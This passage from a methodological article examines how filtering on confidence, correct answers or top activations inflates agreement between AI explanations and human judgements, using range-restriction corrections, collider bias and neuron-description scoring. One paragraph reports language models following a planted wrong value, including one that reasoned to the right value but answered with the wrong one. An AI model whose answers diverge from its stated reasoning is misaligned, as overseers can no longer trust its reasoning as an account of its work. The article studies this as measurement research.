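The formula follows from the fixed slope and scatter. Write sₓ and s_y for the spreads of the explanation score and the human score among the kept cases. The slope is r × s_y / sₓ and the scatter variance is s_y²(1 − r²). Among all cases, the explanation score has a spread of U × sₓ, so:

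variance of all human scores = slope² × (U × sₓ)² + scatter variance = s_y²[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

R = slope × (U × sₓ) / spread of all human scores = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

For the images above +1, U is 1 / 0.446 = 2.24 and r is 0.249, so the formula gives 0.559 / 1.118 = 0.50. For the images at both ends, U is 1 / 1.589 = 0.629 and r is 0.676, so the formula gives 0.425 / 0.851 = 0.50. Both results match the correlation on all images.

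According to Dunbar and Linn, Karl Pearson introduced the method in 1903 and Lawley extended it to any number of variables in 1943–44. The method is often called Thorndike's correction, or "Case II", because it is one of three equations Thorndike gave in 1949. Le and Schmidt (2006) describe it as by far the most widely used of the three. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives an equivalent formula for use in statistical software.

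Researchers mostly use the formula to raise correlations that selection has lowered. Preacher and colleagues point out that it can also lower correlations inflated by selecting extreme groups, although they had not seen any recent study use it that way.

The correction needs the spread of the explanation score on all cases. Psychologists often find this the hardest number to get, but it is usually easy to compute for a set of images. With the SAT and ACT scores, the full spread was 1.95 times the spread among people who scored above 1,200. Putting this ratio and the restricted correlation of 0.43 into the formula gives 0.68, close to the actual 0.66.

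The correction relies on assumptions about the excluded cases:

- The average human score rises in a straight line with the explanation score, over the whole scale.
- Human scores scatter equally widely around that line everywhere.
- The filter selects on the explanation score alone, so that among images with the same explanation score, whether an image is kept has nothing to do with its human score.

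Data from the kept cases cannot fully test these assumptions. Suppose that human scores follow the line above +1 and below −1 but average 0 in between, with the same scatter around the average. The images at the two ends would still have a correlation of 0.68 and a corrected value of 0.50, but the correlation on all images would be only 0.41. Preacher and colleagues make the same objection to using extreme groups, which can hide any pattern that appears only in the middle.

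Concept labels are likely to violate the assumptions that the line is straight and the scatter is constant. If the human score is the fraction of annotators who saw the concept, it cannot go above 1, so the line has to flatten and the scatter has to shrink as the explanation score rises and nearly all annotators say "present".

### Correcting for a filter on something else

Confidence filters often select on a variable other than the two being compared. For example, a study might compare concept scores with human judgements but keep only the images on which the model was confident about its final answer. Le and Schmidt say that selection in practice is almost always indirect in this way.

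Pearson's formula for three variables covers such cases. Let x be the explanation score, y the human score and z the variable used for selection. The correlations r are those among the kept cases, and U is now the full spread of z divided by its spread among the kept cases:

R = [r_xy + r_xz × r_yz × (U² − 1)] / √{[1 + r_xz²(U² − 1)] × [1 + r_yz²(U² − 1)]}

If z is the explanation score itself, r_xz is 1 and the formula reduces to Thorndike's correction. Otherwise, the choice of formula matters. Dunbar and Linn started with a correlation of 0.60 between a test and a performance measure, then kept the top half of cases on a third variable, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the test. The correlation between test and performance fell to 0.41. The three-variable formula corrected it to 0.59. Thorndike's correction, which assumes that cases were selected on the test, gave only 0.54.

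A filter can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Dunbar and Linn describe two predictors whose correlations with an outcome are 0.50 and 0.45 in the full population. When they kept only the top 30% of cases on the better predictor, its correlation fell to 0.29 and the other's to 0.33. An explanation method would be at a similar disadvantage if researchers compared it with another method on only the images to which it gave its highest scores.

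The three-variable formula fails for a natural definition of confidence. Suppose a method's confidence about water is the distance of its explanation score from 0, so that scores of +1.5 and −1.5 both have a confidence of 1.5. Keeping only the images with a confidence above 1 then means keeping those with scores above +1 or below −1, which raises the correlation from 0.50 to 0.68.

High confidence is equally common for positive and negative scores, so confidence has a correlation of 0 with both the explanation score and the human score. The formula then reduces to R = r_xy, and the "corrected" value is 0.68, the same as the inflated one.

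Dunbar and Linn list two conditions for formulas of this kind: straight-line relations with the selection variable and equal scatter around those lines. A check for straight lines would find nothing wrong here, because the average explanation score is 0 at every level of confidence. But the scatter is unequal, since the explanation scores are +1 and −1 at a confidence of 1, and +2 and −2 at a confidence of 2. This example contradicts Aitken (1936), who argued in *A further note on multivariate selection* that the selection formulas hold for a population of any shape.

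A researcher can detect the problem without human labels. *Indirect Selection* gives a related formula for how much selection on one variable should change the spread of another, and it predicts no change when their correlation is 0. But in this example the spread of the explanation score rises from 1 to 1.59, so the three-variable correction is unsafe.

Here confidence is calculated from the explanation score, so the filter depends on that score alone, and Thorndike's correction recovers the unfiltered correlation of 0.50.

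Correction is harder if confidence comes from a different score, such as the one behind the model's final answer. *Indirect Selection* simulates a third score that has a correlation of 0.80 with each of the other two. Keeping only the cases where this third score was above +1 or below −1 raised the correlation between the other two from 0.50 to 0.74. The three-variable formula can recover the original 0.50 if the researcher has saved the third score with its sign, but it again changes nothing if only the score's distance from 0 is available. Researchers who filter on confidence should therefore also save the signed score.

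A newer correction, Case IV, can be used when the selection variable was never recorded. It assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same value of the measured predictor. *Revisiting Case IV* argues that this assumption can't be tested and may be difficult to meet. For images, it would fail if, among photographs with the same explanation score, sharp ones were more likely than blurred ones to pass the filter and also received higher human scores.

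The choice of assumption can change the corrected correlation considerably. *Indirect Selection* compares two corrections on real test scores, for people selected by their SAT verbal score. The correlation between SAT mathematics and ACT scores was 0.49 in this group and 0.61 in the full data. A correction that assumed selection affected the ACT score only through the mathematics score gave 0.57. A more flexible correction, which allowed selection to affect both scores directly, gave 0.69, further from the full-data value. Without the full data, a researcher could not have known which correction to prefer.

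### How well the corrections work on imperfect data

Psychologists have tested these formulas by hiding part of a complete dataset and comparing the corrected correlation with the true one. They used test scores and performance measures rather than explanations. Their filters favoured high scorers, so their results are most relevant to filters that keep the top of a scale.

Dunbar and Linn review several of these studies. Corrected correlations tended to be too low if the line was flatter at the extremes than in the middle, and too high if the scatter was smaller at the extremes and the filter kept less than half of the cases. In a simulation that combined the two problems, the flatter line usually had the larger effect, so the corrected correlations were too low on average.

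In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman used the test scores of 913 schoolchildren to build six data sets with curved trends or uneven scatter. They selected cases partly or wholly on a second test, then applied Thorndike's correction as if selection had depended only on the first. With 80% of cases kept, the corrected correlation was within 21% of the true one. With 70% kept, some errors reached 37%, and many confidence filters keep far fewer cases than that.

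In five of the six data sets, the corrected value was still consistently closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the other, the line became steeper and the scatter smaller at high scores, and the correction overshot so far that leaving the correlation alone was better in almost every case. Gross and Fleischman give a ratio that explains this:

W = (slope among kept cases / slope among all cases) × (scatter among all cases / scatter among kept cases)

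Scatter here is a standard deviation. The correction is exact when W is 1, too low when W is below 1, and too high when W is above 1. A steeper line and smaller scatter both raise W, while a flatter line lowers it. When nearly all annotators agree, we expect a flatter line and smaller scatter, so the errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel completely.

Even an unbiased correction makes the estimate less precise. Dunbar and Linn give standard errors for a corrected correlation of 0.50 based on 100 kept cases. When the full spread is 2.2 times the restricted spread, close to the value for images above +1, correction raises the standard error from 0.094 to 0.148. A 95% interval around the corrected value would run from about 0.2 to 0.8. Matching the precision of the uncorrected estimate would take about 147 more cases.

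For a test of explanations, those extra labels would be more useful on images the filter excluded. They could show whether the line and the scatter continue there as the formula assumes, which more labels on the kept images cannot show.

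## When the filter itself creates agreement: collider bias

A filter can make explanations agree with human judgements even if the two are unrelated in the full set of cases. This can happen when both influence which cases pass.

### Colliders and Berkson's paradox

*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect with two coins and a bell. Someone tosses both coins and rings the bell if at least one lands heads. Anyone who hears the bell and sees that one coin landed tails knows that the other landed heads. The coins are therefore negatively associated among the tosses where the bell rang, even though neither coin affects the other.

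The bell is a collider, a variable that two others influence. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can create an association between those two variables or change an existing one. Statisticians call this collider bias. Its best-known form is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson's 1946 paper on hospital data.

*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) reworks Berkson's figures. In a population of 10 million, 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. Each condition makes a hospital stay more likely. Among hospital patients, 4.9% of those with diabetes have an inflamed gallbladder, compared with 3.3% of the others. A researcher who studied only patients would conclude that the two diseases are linked. With different admission rates, the association among patients is negative.

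### Three filters on unrelated explanations and labels

Suppose an explanation method marks "water" as present in half of 10,000 images. Annotators also see water in half of them, but the two judgements are independent, so each of the four combinations has 2,500 images. Agreement is 50% and kappa is 0. Now apply three different filters to the same images:

- The matching filter keeps 80% of the images on which the explanation and the annotators agree, and 20% of the rest.
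- The either-one filter keeps an image if the explanation, the annotators or both mark water as present.
- The multiplying filter gives each image two factors, one for the explanation and one for the annotators. Each factor is 0.9 for "present" and 0.1 for "absent", and their product is the image's chance of passing.

| Filter | Both present | Only explanation | Only annotators | Both absent | Agreement | Kappa |
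|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% | 0 |
| Matching | 2,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Either-one | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 33% | −0.5 |
| Multiplying | 2,025 | 225 | 225 | 25 | 82% | 0 |

The matching filter produces a respectable kappa from explanations that carry no information about the labels. Among the 5,000 images it excludes, agreement is below chance, at 20%, with a kappa of −0.6.

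The either-one filter works like the bell. It removes 2,500 matches and no mismatches, so agreement falls below chance.

The multiplying filter gives the highest percent agreement of the three, but its kappa is 0. Each judgement is "present" for 90% of the kept images, and two unrelated judgements with that rate agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time by chance. The selection gap is 32 points here and 30 points with the matching filter, so percent agreement alone does not show that only the matching filter created an association among the kept images. The multiplying filter created a negative association among the images it excluded, where agreement is 39% and kappa is −0.31.

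### Which way the bias goes

The odds ratio distinguishes these filters more clearly than percent agreement does. It is the number of images labeled "present" on both sides times the number labeled "absent" on both sides, divided by the product of the two mismatch counts. A value of 1 means no association, and a higher value means the two sides tend to match. The ratio is 1 for all 10,000 images, 16 after the matching filter, 0 after the either-one filter and 1 after the multiplying filter.

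Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, start from a known formula for this change:

odds ratio among kept cases = odds ratio among all cases × interaction factor

interaction factor = P(keep | both present) × P(keep | both absent) / [P(keep | only explanation) × P(keep | only annotators)]

The formula holds because a filter multiplies the expected count in each cell by that cell's chance of passing. For the three filters, the factor is:

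Matching: (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2) = 16

Either-one: (1 × 0) / (1 × 1) = 0

Multiplying: (0.81 × 0.01) / (0.09 × 0.09) = 1

The factor is 1 if the chance of passing is a product of one term for the explanation and one for the label. This includes any filter that depends on only one of them. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, show that filtering under the same condition does not bias the slope in a linear regression, the relevant case for graded scores. When the condition fails, the bias in the slope is proportional to the interaction. Other measures can still shift without any interaction, as percent agreement does under the multiplying filter.

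Researchers seldom know the four probabilities, but they may know whether each variable makes selection more or less likely. Jiang and Ding show that if both variables make selection more likely, and having both adds no more than their separate effects would suggest, the odds ratio among the kept cases is at most the true one. Elwert and Winship's Hollywood example, summarised in *Covariates*, fits this rule. Talent and beauty both help actors succeed, so a successful actor without talent is probably beautiful. As a result, the two qualities are negatively associated among successful actors.

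If one variable makes selection more likely and the other makes it less likely, the odds ratio among the kept cases is at least as high as the true one, provided that the interaction is not negative. Munafò and colleagues compared a British birth cohort with a sub-study of about 1,000 of its mothers. Mothers with a degree were more likely to be in the sub-study, and mothers who had smoked were less likely. The odds ratio between smoking and having a degree was 0.45 in the cohort and 0.61 in the sub-study. When a genetic score linked to smoking replaced smoking itself, the odds ratio was 1.01 in the cohort and 1.20 in the sub-study. Both odds ratios rose, as predicted, but the sub-study was small enough that chance could explain the increases. The score also barely predicted who had smoked, so selection alone is unlikely to account for the rise to 1.20.

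No general rule gives the sign of the association among selected cases when two variables affect selection in the same direction and strengthen each other's effect. In Berkson's first hospital, for example, diabetes alone made admission 1.4 times as likely and gallbladder inflammation alone made it 1.1 times as likely. Having both made it 2.3 times as likely, more than the 1.5 times that multiplying the two would give, so the association among patients was positive.

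The matching filter takes another form, in which a "present" explanation raises an image's chance of passing if the annotators also marked the concept present, and lowers it if they marked it absent. Nguyen and colleagues prove that when an effect reverses like this and the two variables are independent before filtering, the bias is positive on one side of the filter and negative on the other.

### How this differs from keeping easy cases

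When a filter favours easy cases, such as sharp photographs, confidence and agreement are already linked before filtering because both depend on how easy the case is. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* distinguishes a similar bias from collider bias. In this similar bias, a third variable changes the strength of an effect and also influences selection, so the average effect differs between the selected people and the full population.

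Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, discuss a related distinction for causal effects. An estimate from selected people can be correct for them but wrong for the population, because the true effect differs between the two. With collider bias, the estimate can be wrong even for the selected people.

An agreement score measures only how often two judgements match, so the 80% from the matching filter is correct for the kept images. But it would be wrong to conclude from it that the explanations respond to water. If a researcher edited the water out of those images, the annotators would change their labels, but explanations that have nothing to do with water would stay the same. On sharp photographs, however, the explanations may depend on the concept.

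Labels for the excluded images can help tell the two apart. If ease is the only reason for the gap, agreement on the excluded images should fall towards chance but not below it. The 20% after the matching filter is far below chance, which suggests a collider but doesn't prove one, since a method could also get a concept backwards on certain kinds of image. Above-chance agreement doesn't rule out a collider either, because the explanations may be partly right to begin with.

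### How confidence can depend on a label the model never sees

The matching filter seems like an unrealistic model of confidence. An image's chance of passing the filter depends on its human label, but a classifier computes its confidence from the image alone, possibly before annotators have labeled it.

But the filter does not need access to the label to create this bias. According to Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, the same bias arises when selection depends on causes of the two variables instead of the variables themselves.

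In a set of bird images, half the birds might be in front of water and half might have webbed feet, independently of each other. The explanation assigns the concept "water bird" mostly based on the background, and annotators assign it mostly based on the feet. Each assignment matches its own cue 90% of the time. Across all images, the two assignments agree 50% of the time.

The classifier uses both cues, so it is confident when they point the same way. A filter on its confidence keeps 80% of the images with matching cues and 20% of the others. Agreement between explanations and annotators on the kept images is then:

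0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 69%

The agreement rate is 0.82 when the cues match and 0.18 when they do not. Kappa rises from 0 to 0.38, although the filter used only the pixels.

The bias is weaker than the matching filter's because the cues don't fully determine the judgements. Nguyen and colleagues show that the association between two variables is the association the filter creates between their causes, multiplied by the effect of each cause on its own variable. Here each effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so kappa is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.38. If each side followed its cue only 70% of the time, kappa would be 0.10 and agreement 55%.

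Indirect effects can be much smaller than that. Munafò and colleagues simulated a genetic score whose correlation with a trait was 0.30. The trait and a separate outcome each changed the odds of taking part in the study by a factor of 1.8 per standard deviation. The score and the outcome were unrelated in the population, and the regression slope among participants was only −0.008. The simulated studies, with about 500,000 participants each, detected this slope every time, but a study of 1,000 images would almost never detect it. The bias was small partly because only about 1 person in 18 took part. When selection is that rare, the two effects nearly multiply in the probability of taking part, so the interaction factor is close to 1.

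Whether the filter raises or lowers agreement depends on whether it keeps both ends of the classifier's scale or only one. Confident "water bird" and confident "not a water bird" predictions are at opposite ends, and keeping both favours images whose cues match. Gkatzionis and colleagues study a selection rule of this kind, among others. If a researcher instead kept every image in which at least one cue pointed to a water bird, agreement would fall to 39%.

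Whether confidence is a collider depends on why it is related to the labels. A classifier trained on human labels learns to use the cues that people use, such as webbed feet, so its confidence and the label of a new image have a common cause. For confidence to be a collider, a separate cue must also influence both the confidence and the explanation. If the explanation and the annotators rely on the same cue, they agree for a good reason, even without the filter. The label can also affect confidence directly if the test image was in the training data, because the classifier may have memorised it.

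Shared typicality usually means that an image is clear and ordinary, which is a common cause. But "typical" can also mean that separate cues fit together, as when a bird with webbed feet is swimming. In that sense, typicality is a collider, and a filter on confidence selects on one of its effects. The water-bird example could then be mistaken for selection on ease, since agreement is 82% on images with matching cues, whether or not the classifier is confident. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to record the cues separately.

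Correctness is the clearest collider of the three, because it depends on both the model's answer and the right answer. In a test with bird photographs, the explanation depends on the model's answer, and the species largely determines labels such as "red beak". Keeping only correct answers therefore favours photographs on which the explanation matches the concept labels. In the extreme case, the task is to say whether the concept is present, and the explanation repeats the model's answer. All the kept explanations then match the labels, even if the model was guessing. It is unknown how much this effect contributes to the gap in Aysel and colleagues' bird data.

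Some published tests of written reasoning use filters like these. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found analyses by Arcuschin and colleagues and by Bogdan and colleagues that kept only correct answers. Tutek and colleagues kept questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, whether or not it was right. This matching filter compares two of the model's own answers and uses no human label. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so the review does not show how common such filters are.

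### Shortcuts, correct answers and reversed rankings

Pan and Pan also built a causal model of what happens when researchers keep only correct answers. Whether a language model answers a problem correctly can depend on whether it relies on its written steps and whether it has a shortcut, such as a hint that gives away the answer. This makes correctness a collider. Pan and Pan assume that reliance and shortcuts are independent among problems of equal difficulty, but keeping only correct answers can make them dependent. For example, if the language model solved a problem without relying on its steps, it probably had a shortcut.

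Their simplest version, strict reliance, assumes that the language model responds properly to an edited step if and only if it relies on its steps. Let p be the share of problems on which it does so, g₁ its accuracy on those problems and g₀ its accuracy on the rest. The population score is p, and Bayes' rule gives the subset score:

subset score = p g₁ / [p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀]

selection gap = p(1 − p)(g₁ − g₀) / [p g₁ + (1 − p) g₀]

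This is a special case of the general formula for the gap, because the numerator is a covariance and the denominator is the coverage. Filtering overstates faithfulness if relying on the steps makes a right answer more likely, and understates it if relying on them makes one less likely.

Suppose a language model relies on its steps for 50 of 100 problems and gets all 50 right. It has a shortcut on 10 of the other 50, gets those right and fails the remaining 40. The population score, the share of all problems where the model relies on its steps, is 50%. The subset score, the same share among the 60 problems it gets right, is 83%. The subset score would be 100% if the model had no shortcuts, and would fall to 50%, equal to the population score, if it had shortcuts on all of the other 50 problems.

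In this example, shortcuts make the gap smaller. The gap exists because reliance affects correctness, and it would exist even if nothing else affected correctness. Pan and Pan present the formula as part of their account of collider bias, but filtering can raise an average without any collider.

The same reasoning shows when a filter reverses the ranking of two language models. Among correct answers, the odds of reliance are the original odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by g₁ / g₀. If model A relies on its steps less often than model B, A still gets the higher subset score when:

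(g₁ / g₀ for A) / (g₁ / g₀ for B) > (odds of reliance for B) / (odds of reliance for A)

Pan and Pan give an example in which both models have a 100% chance of answering correctly with reliance and a shortcut, 80% with a shortcut alone, 0.1% with reliance alone and 5% with neither.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Has a shortcut | 90% | 1% |
| Population score (p) | 45% | 70% |
| Accuracy when relying on its steps (g₁) | 90.0% | 1.1% |
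| Accuracy otherwise (g₀) | 72.5% | 5.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 2.5% |
| Subset score | 50.4% | 30.8% |

The left side of the condition is 6.5 and the right side is 2.9, so the ranking reverses. But the example is extreme. Model B gets only 2.5% of problems right, and relying on the steps without a shortcut has a lower success rate than having neither. Pan and Pan tried 39,999 versions of model A, and 40.6% of them reversed the ranking. When they raised the success rate of reliance alone from 0.1% to 5%, only 3.6% reversed it, and at 10% only three versions did.

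Jiang and Ding's interaction factor explains the drop. For reliance and shortcuts, the factor is 62.5 at a success rate of 0.1%, 1.25 at 5% and 0.63 at 10%. A model with more shortcuts and less reliance can overtake the other model only if the factor is above 1.

Real models may not have the same success rates, which makes a reversal much easier. Suppose model A relies on its steps for 50% of problems, with an accuracy of 90% on those and 30% on the rest. Model B relies on its steps for 60% of problems and has an accuracy of 60% either way. Both are right 60% of the time overall, but the subset score is 75% for A and 60% for B. Comparing two models on correct answers alone could therefore favor the less faithful one, and their overall accuracy would not reveal the mistake.

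Pan and Pan's main runs neither confirm nor rule out the shortcut pathway. Their detector found no shortcut use in these runs, but it could miss the use of a correct hint, and 72% of the hints were correct. A simplified version of strict reliance, which assumes that reliance or a shortcut always leads to the right answer, also fits the data badly. It predicted gaps of 12 to 56 points for the four deployments, but the measured gaps were 1.6 to 7.4 points. For one deployment, it also implied a negative share of problems with shortcuts.

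Language models do take shortcuts under pressure. In a separate test, Pan and Pan told several models to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used it on all 12 scorable problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 6 and Kimi K3 on 2 of 6, while two other models never did. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked out the right value in its written steps but answered with the wrong one. Keeping only correct answers would exclude every problem on which a model used the wrong value, and those problems give the clearest evidence that its answer did not follow from its reasoning.

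## Explanations of neurons judged on their strongest activations

Some published tests of written reasoning keep only correct answers. Researchers who describe single features in words usually filter by activation strength instead, and many do so both when they write the description and when they check it.

### How a feature gets its description

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a large set of images or texts through the model and record the feature's activation on each one.
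2. Sort them by activation and keep the highest few, such as the top ten or the top 0.2%.
3. Ask a person or a language model what the kept inputs have in common, and write the answer as a short phrase, such as "dogs".
4. Show raters some of the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the phrase fits. The score is the share of inputs it fits.

Methods differ mostly in the third step. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ones for vision models. MILAN trains a small network to write the phrase, Describe-and-Dissect prompts existing language models, and MAIA gives a language model tools to edit images or generate new ones while it works out a description.

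The fourth step is a confidence filter, because only inputs above an activation threshold count towards the score. In a set of 50,000 images, the top 0.2% is 100 images. Scoring a description on the same images it was written from also raises the score, since someone who looks at ten dog photographs and writes "dogs" has picked a phrase that fits those ten. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend writing the description on one set of data and scoring it on another. This prevents overfitting to particular images, but raters who see only the strongest activations in the new set are still judging a filtered sample.

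### One feature, three scores

Suppose a feature is active on 2,000 of 50,000 images, and its description is "dogs". The 100 images that activate it most strongly all show dogs, but only 600 of the 2,000 active images do. The whole set has 3,000 images of dogs.

| Question | Count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 100 strongest images show a dog? | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| How many of all active images show a dog? | 600 of 2,000 | 30% |
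| How many of all dog images activate the feature? | 600 of 3,000 | 20% |

When the feature is active, the concept is present in 100% of the images that pass the filter and 30% of images overall. For a claim about all active images, the coverage is 5% and the selection gap is 70 points.

The 20% instead measures how often the feature is active when the concept is present. It cannot be calculated from the top 100 images, or even from all 2,000 active ones, because neither group includes the 2,400 dog images that do not activate the feature.

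Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of the feature's activity. They therefore call the share of active images that show the concept "recall", and the share of concept images that activate the feature "precision". Anyone who treats the feature as a detector of the concept would swap the two names, so it is safer to describe each share in words.

A feature for animals on grass could produce these numbers. The 1,400 other images that activate it would show sheep and horses in fields, and the 2,400 that don't would show dogs indoors. The label "dogs" would then wrongly exclude the sheep and horses and wrongly include the indoor dogs, and raters who saw only the top 100 images would notice neither error.

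Scores on all 50,000 images differ widely. Percent agreement is 92.4%, because 45,600 images neither show a dog nor activate the feature, but kappa is 0.20 and the correlation is 0.21. Two other common scores exclude those 45,600 images. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of images that both activate the feature and are labelled as dogs by the number that do either, which gives 600 / 4,400 = 14%. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the 30% and the 20%, or 24%.

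### The interpretability illusion in BERT

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about judging neurons by their top inputs. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four text collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and read the ten sentences that most activated each chosen neuron.

Neuron 221 in the last layer was tested on three collections of text, and each suggested a clear but unrelated description of it. In 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and often began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

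Two annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held top-ranked sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top sets and in only 14% of the random ones, so they weren't imagining patterns everywhere. But each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The top sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons, had a pattern in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together in its internal space, so that the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy separate regions of that space, so the same direction leads to different clusters in different collections. If a neuron's top ten sentences share a concept, that is therefore weak evidence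 that the neuron encodes it.

They also looked at the full range of activations, which gave more stable results. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron and word pairs showed a trend, but only 1.9% did in all four collections. That is still far above chance, so some neurons did follow patterns that hold across collections.

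This study did not measure a selection gap, because nobody labelled one fixed concept on the sentences outside the top ten. It also examined only one model, which is now old. Still, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite the study among the reasons interpretability researchers moved away from single neurons.

### Two sanity checks for agreement scores

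A good agreement score should be highest for the right description and lower for one that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The missing-labels test imitates a description that is too narrow by randomly removing half of the correct concept labels. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding random false labels until the number of concept labels doubles, a change that AUC often failed to detect.

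For the earlier example of a unit active on exactly the 10 images out of 1,000 that contain its concept, the two tests change the two shares as follows:

| Labels | Active images with the label | Labelled images that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 correct ones | 100% | 100% |
| Half removed (5 left) | 50% | 100% |
| Doubled (20) | 100% | 50% |

Raters who judge only the images that activate a dog feature cannot detect that "animals" is too broad an explanation, since every dog is also an animal. A study that looks only at images of the proposed concept cannot detect that "poodles" is too narrow, since a feature that is active on all dogs is also active on all poodles.

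Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on 18 scores, using real units from vision and language models and simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. They counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, a score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of units, both real and simulated, in both tests. The table shows the results for real units.

| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Verdict |
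|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs with the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Share of concept inputs that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Percent agreement | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| Pearson correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
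| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |

Only two other scores passed, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Eleven of the 18 failed, mainly because most concepts are rare, and two gave unclear results. On simulated units active on more than 10% of inputs, every score passed the extra-labels test except the share of active inputs with the concept.

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic used the top-and-random correlation to evaluate descriptions of language-model features. Half of the sample comes from the feature's strongest activations and half is drawn at random from all inputs. This seems to solve the problem, because the sample includes inputs on which the feature does not activate.

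Adding random inputs to the sample rarely reveals that a description is too broad. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 100 images out of 50,000 that contain its concept, but the labels wrongly mark another 100 images as containing it. Across all the images, the correlation between activations and labels falls from 1 to 0.71. In a sample of 25 of the 100 strongest images and 25 random ones, the sizes that Oikarinen and colleagues used, there is a 95% chance (0.998²⁵) that none of the random images has a false label, in which case the correlation stays at 1. If one does, the correlation typically falls only to 0.96.

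The top-and-random sample also has far more strong activations than the full data. This widens the spread of activations, which usually raises a correlation, as dropping the middle of a range does. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains an earlier finding that descriptions with very high top-and-random correlations had fairly low F1-scores.

They also compared the scores on units with known functions, such as the neurons in a classifier's last layer that each stand for one class. A good score should rank the correct description above all the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the correlation on all inputs reached 0.88, the share of active inputs with the concept 0.67, and the top-and-random correlation 0.66.

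Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, for example, but depends heavily on a unit's average activation. They also got essentially the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories, which addresses the objection that real descriptions don't go wrong at random.

### Scoring the whole activation range at a reasonable cost

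Showing raters only top inputs saves researchers money on labels. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that labelling every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600 with three raters. A small random sample is cheap but nearly useless for a rare concept. If 1 image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it.

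They used importance sampling instead. This method draws informative images more often and then gives them less weight, so that the estimate still refers to all images. An image's contribution to the correlation is the product of two standardised values, its activation and its concept label. The most informative images are the ones with the largest products, positive or negative. The labels are unknown before the study, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. The estimate is then:

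weight of an image = (1 / number of images) / chance of drawing that image

estimated correlation = average of (weight × standardised activation × standardised label)

An image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample therefore counts for one twentieth as much. Every image keeps at least a small chance of selection, because an image with no chance could never be represented. This is the main difference from a filter on top activations, which gives most images no chance. In tests, importance sampling reached about the same accuracy as uniform sampling with one thirtieth of the labels. Sampling by activation alone, without SigLIP, was less efficient but still much better than uniform sampling.

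Rater errors are a second problem. In a trial on the crowdsourcing website Amazon Mechanical Turk, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept present in 10 of 1,000 images, a single rater would mark it as present in about 9 of the images that contain it and about 129 that don't. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability. If the prior is 1% and two raters both see the concept, the probability that it is present is only 31%. If SigLIP puts the prior at 50%, the same two ratings raise the probability to 98%. With SigLIP priors, the researchers needed about one fifth as many ratings.

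The final study covered 1,000 descriptions, from five methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two vision models. It used 90 images and two raters for each description, at a cost of $0.72 per description and $720 in total. The researchers estimate that the same accuracy would otherwise have cost $108,000. The correlation estimates are still rough, with a typical error in the trial of 12% to 16% of the true correlation.

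The correlations were low, ranging from 0.12 to 0.19 when averaged over both models and two ways of setting the prior. The invented dog feature's correlation of 0.21 would have been slightly above the best method's average. Label noise and the restriction to a single concept per description may each partly explain the low correlations. In automated scoring of one of the two models, the correlation for a method that combines several concepts rose from 0.18 with one concept to 0.29 with about four.

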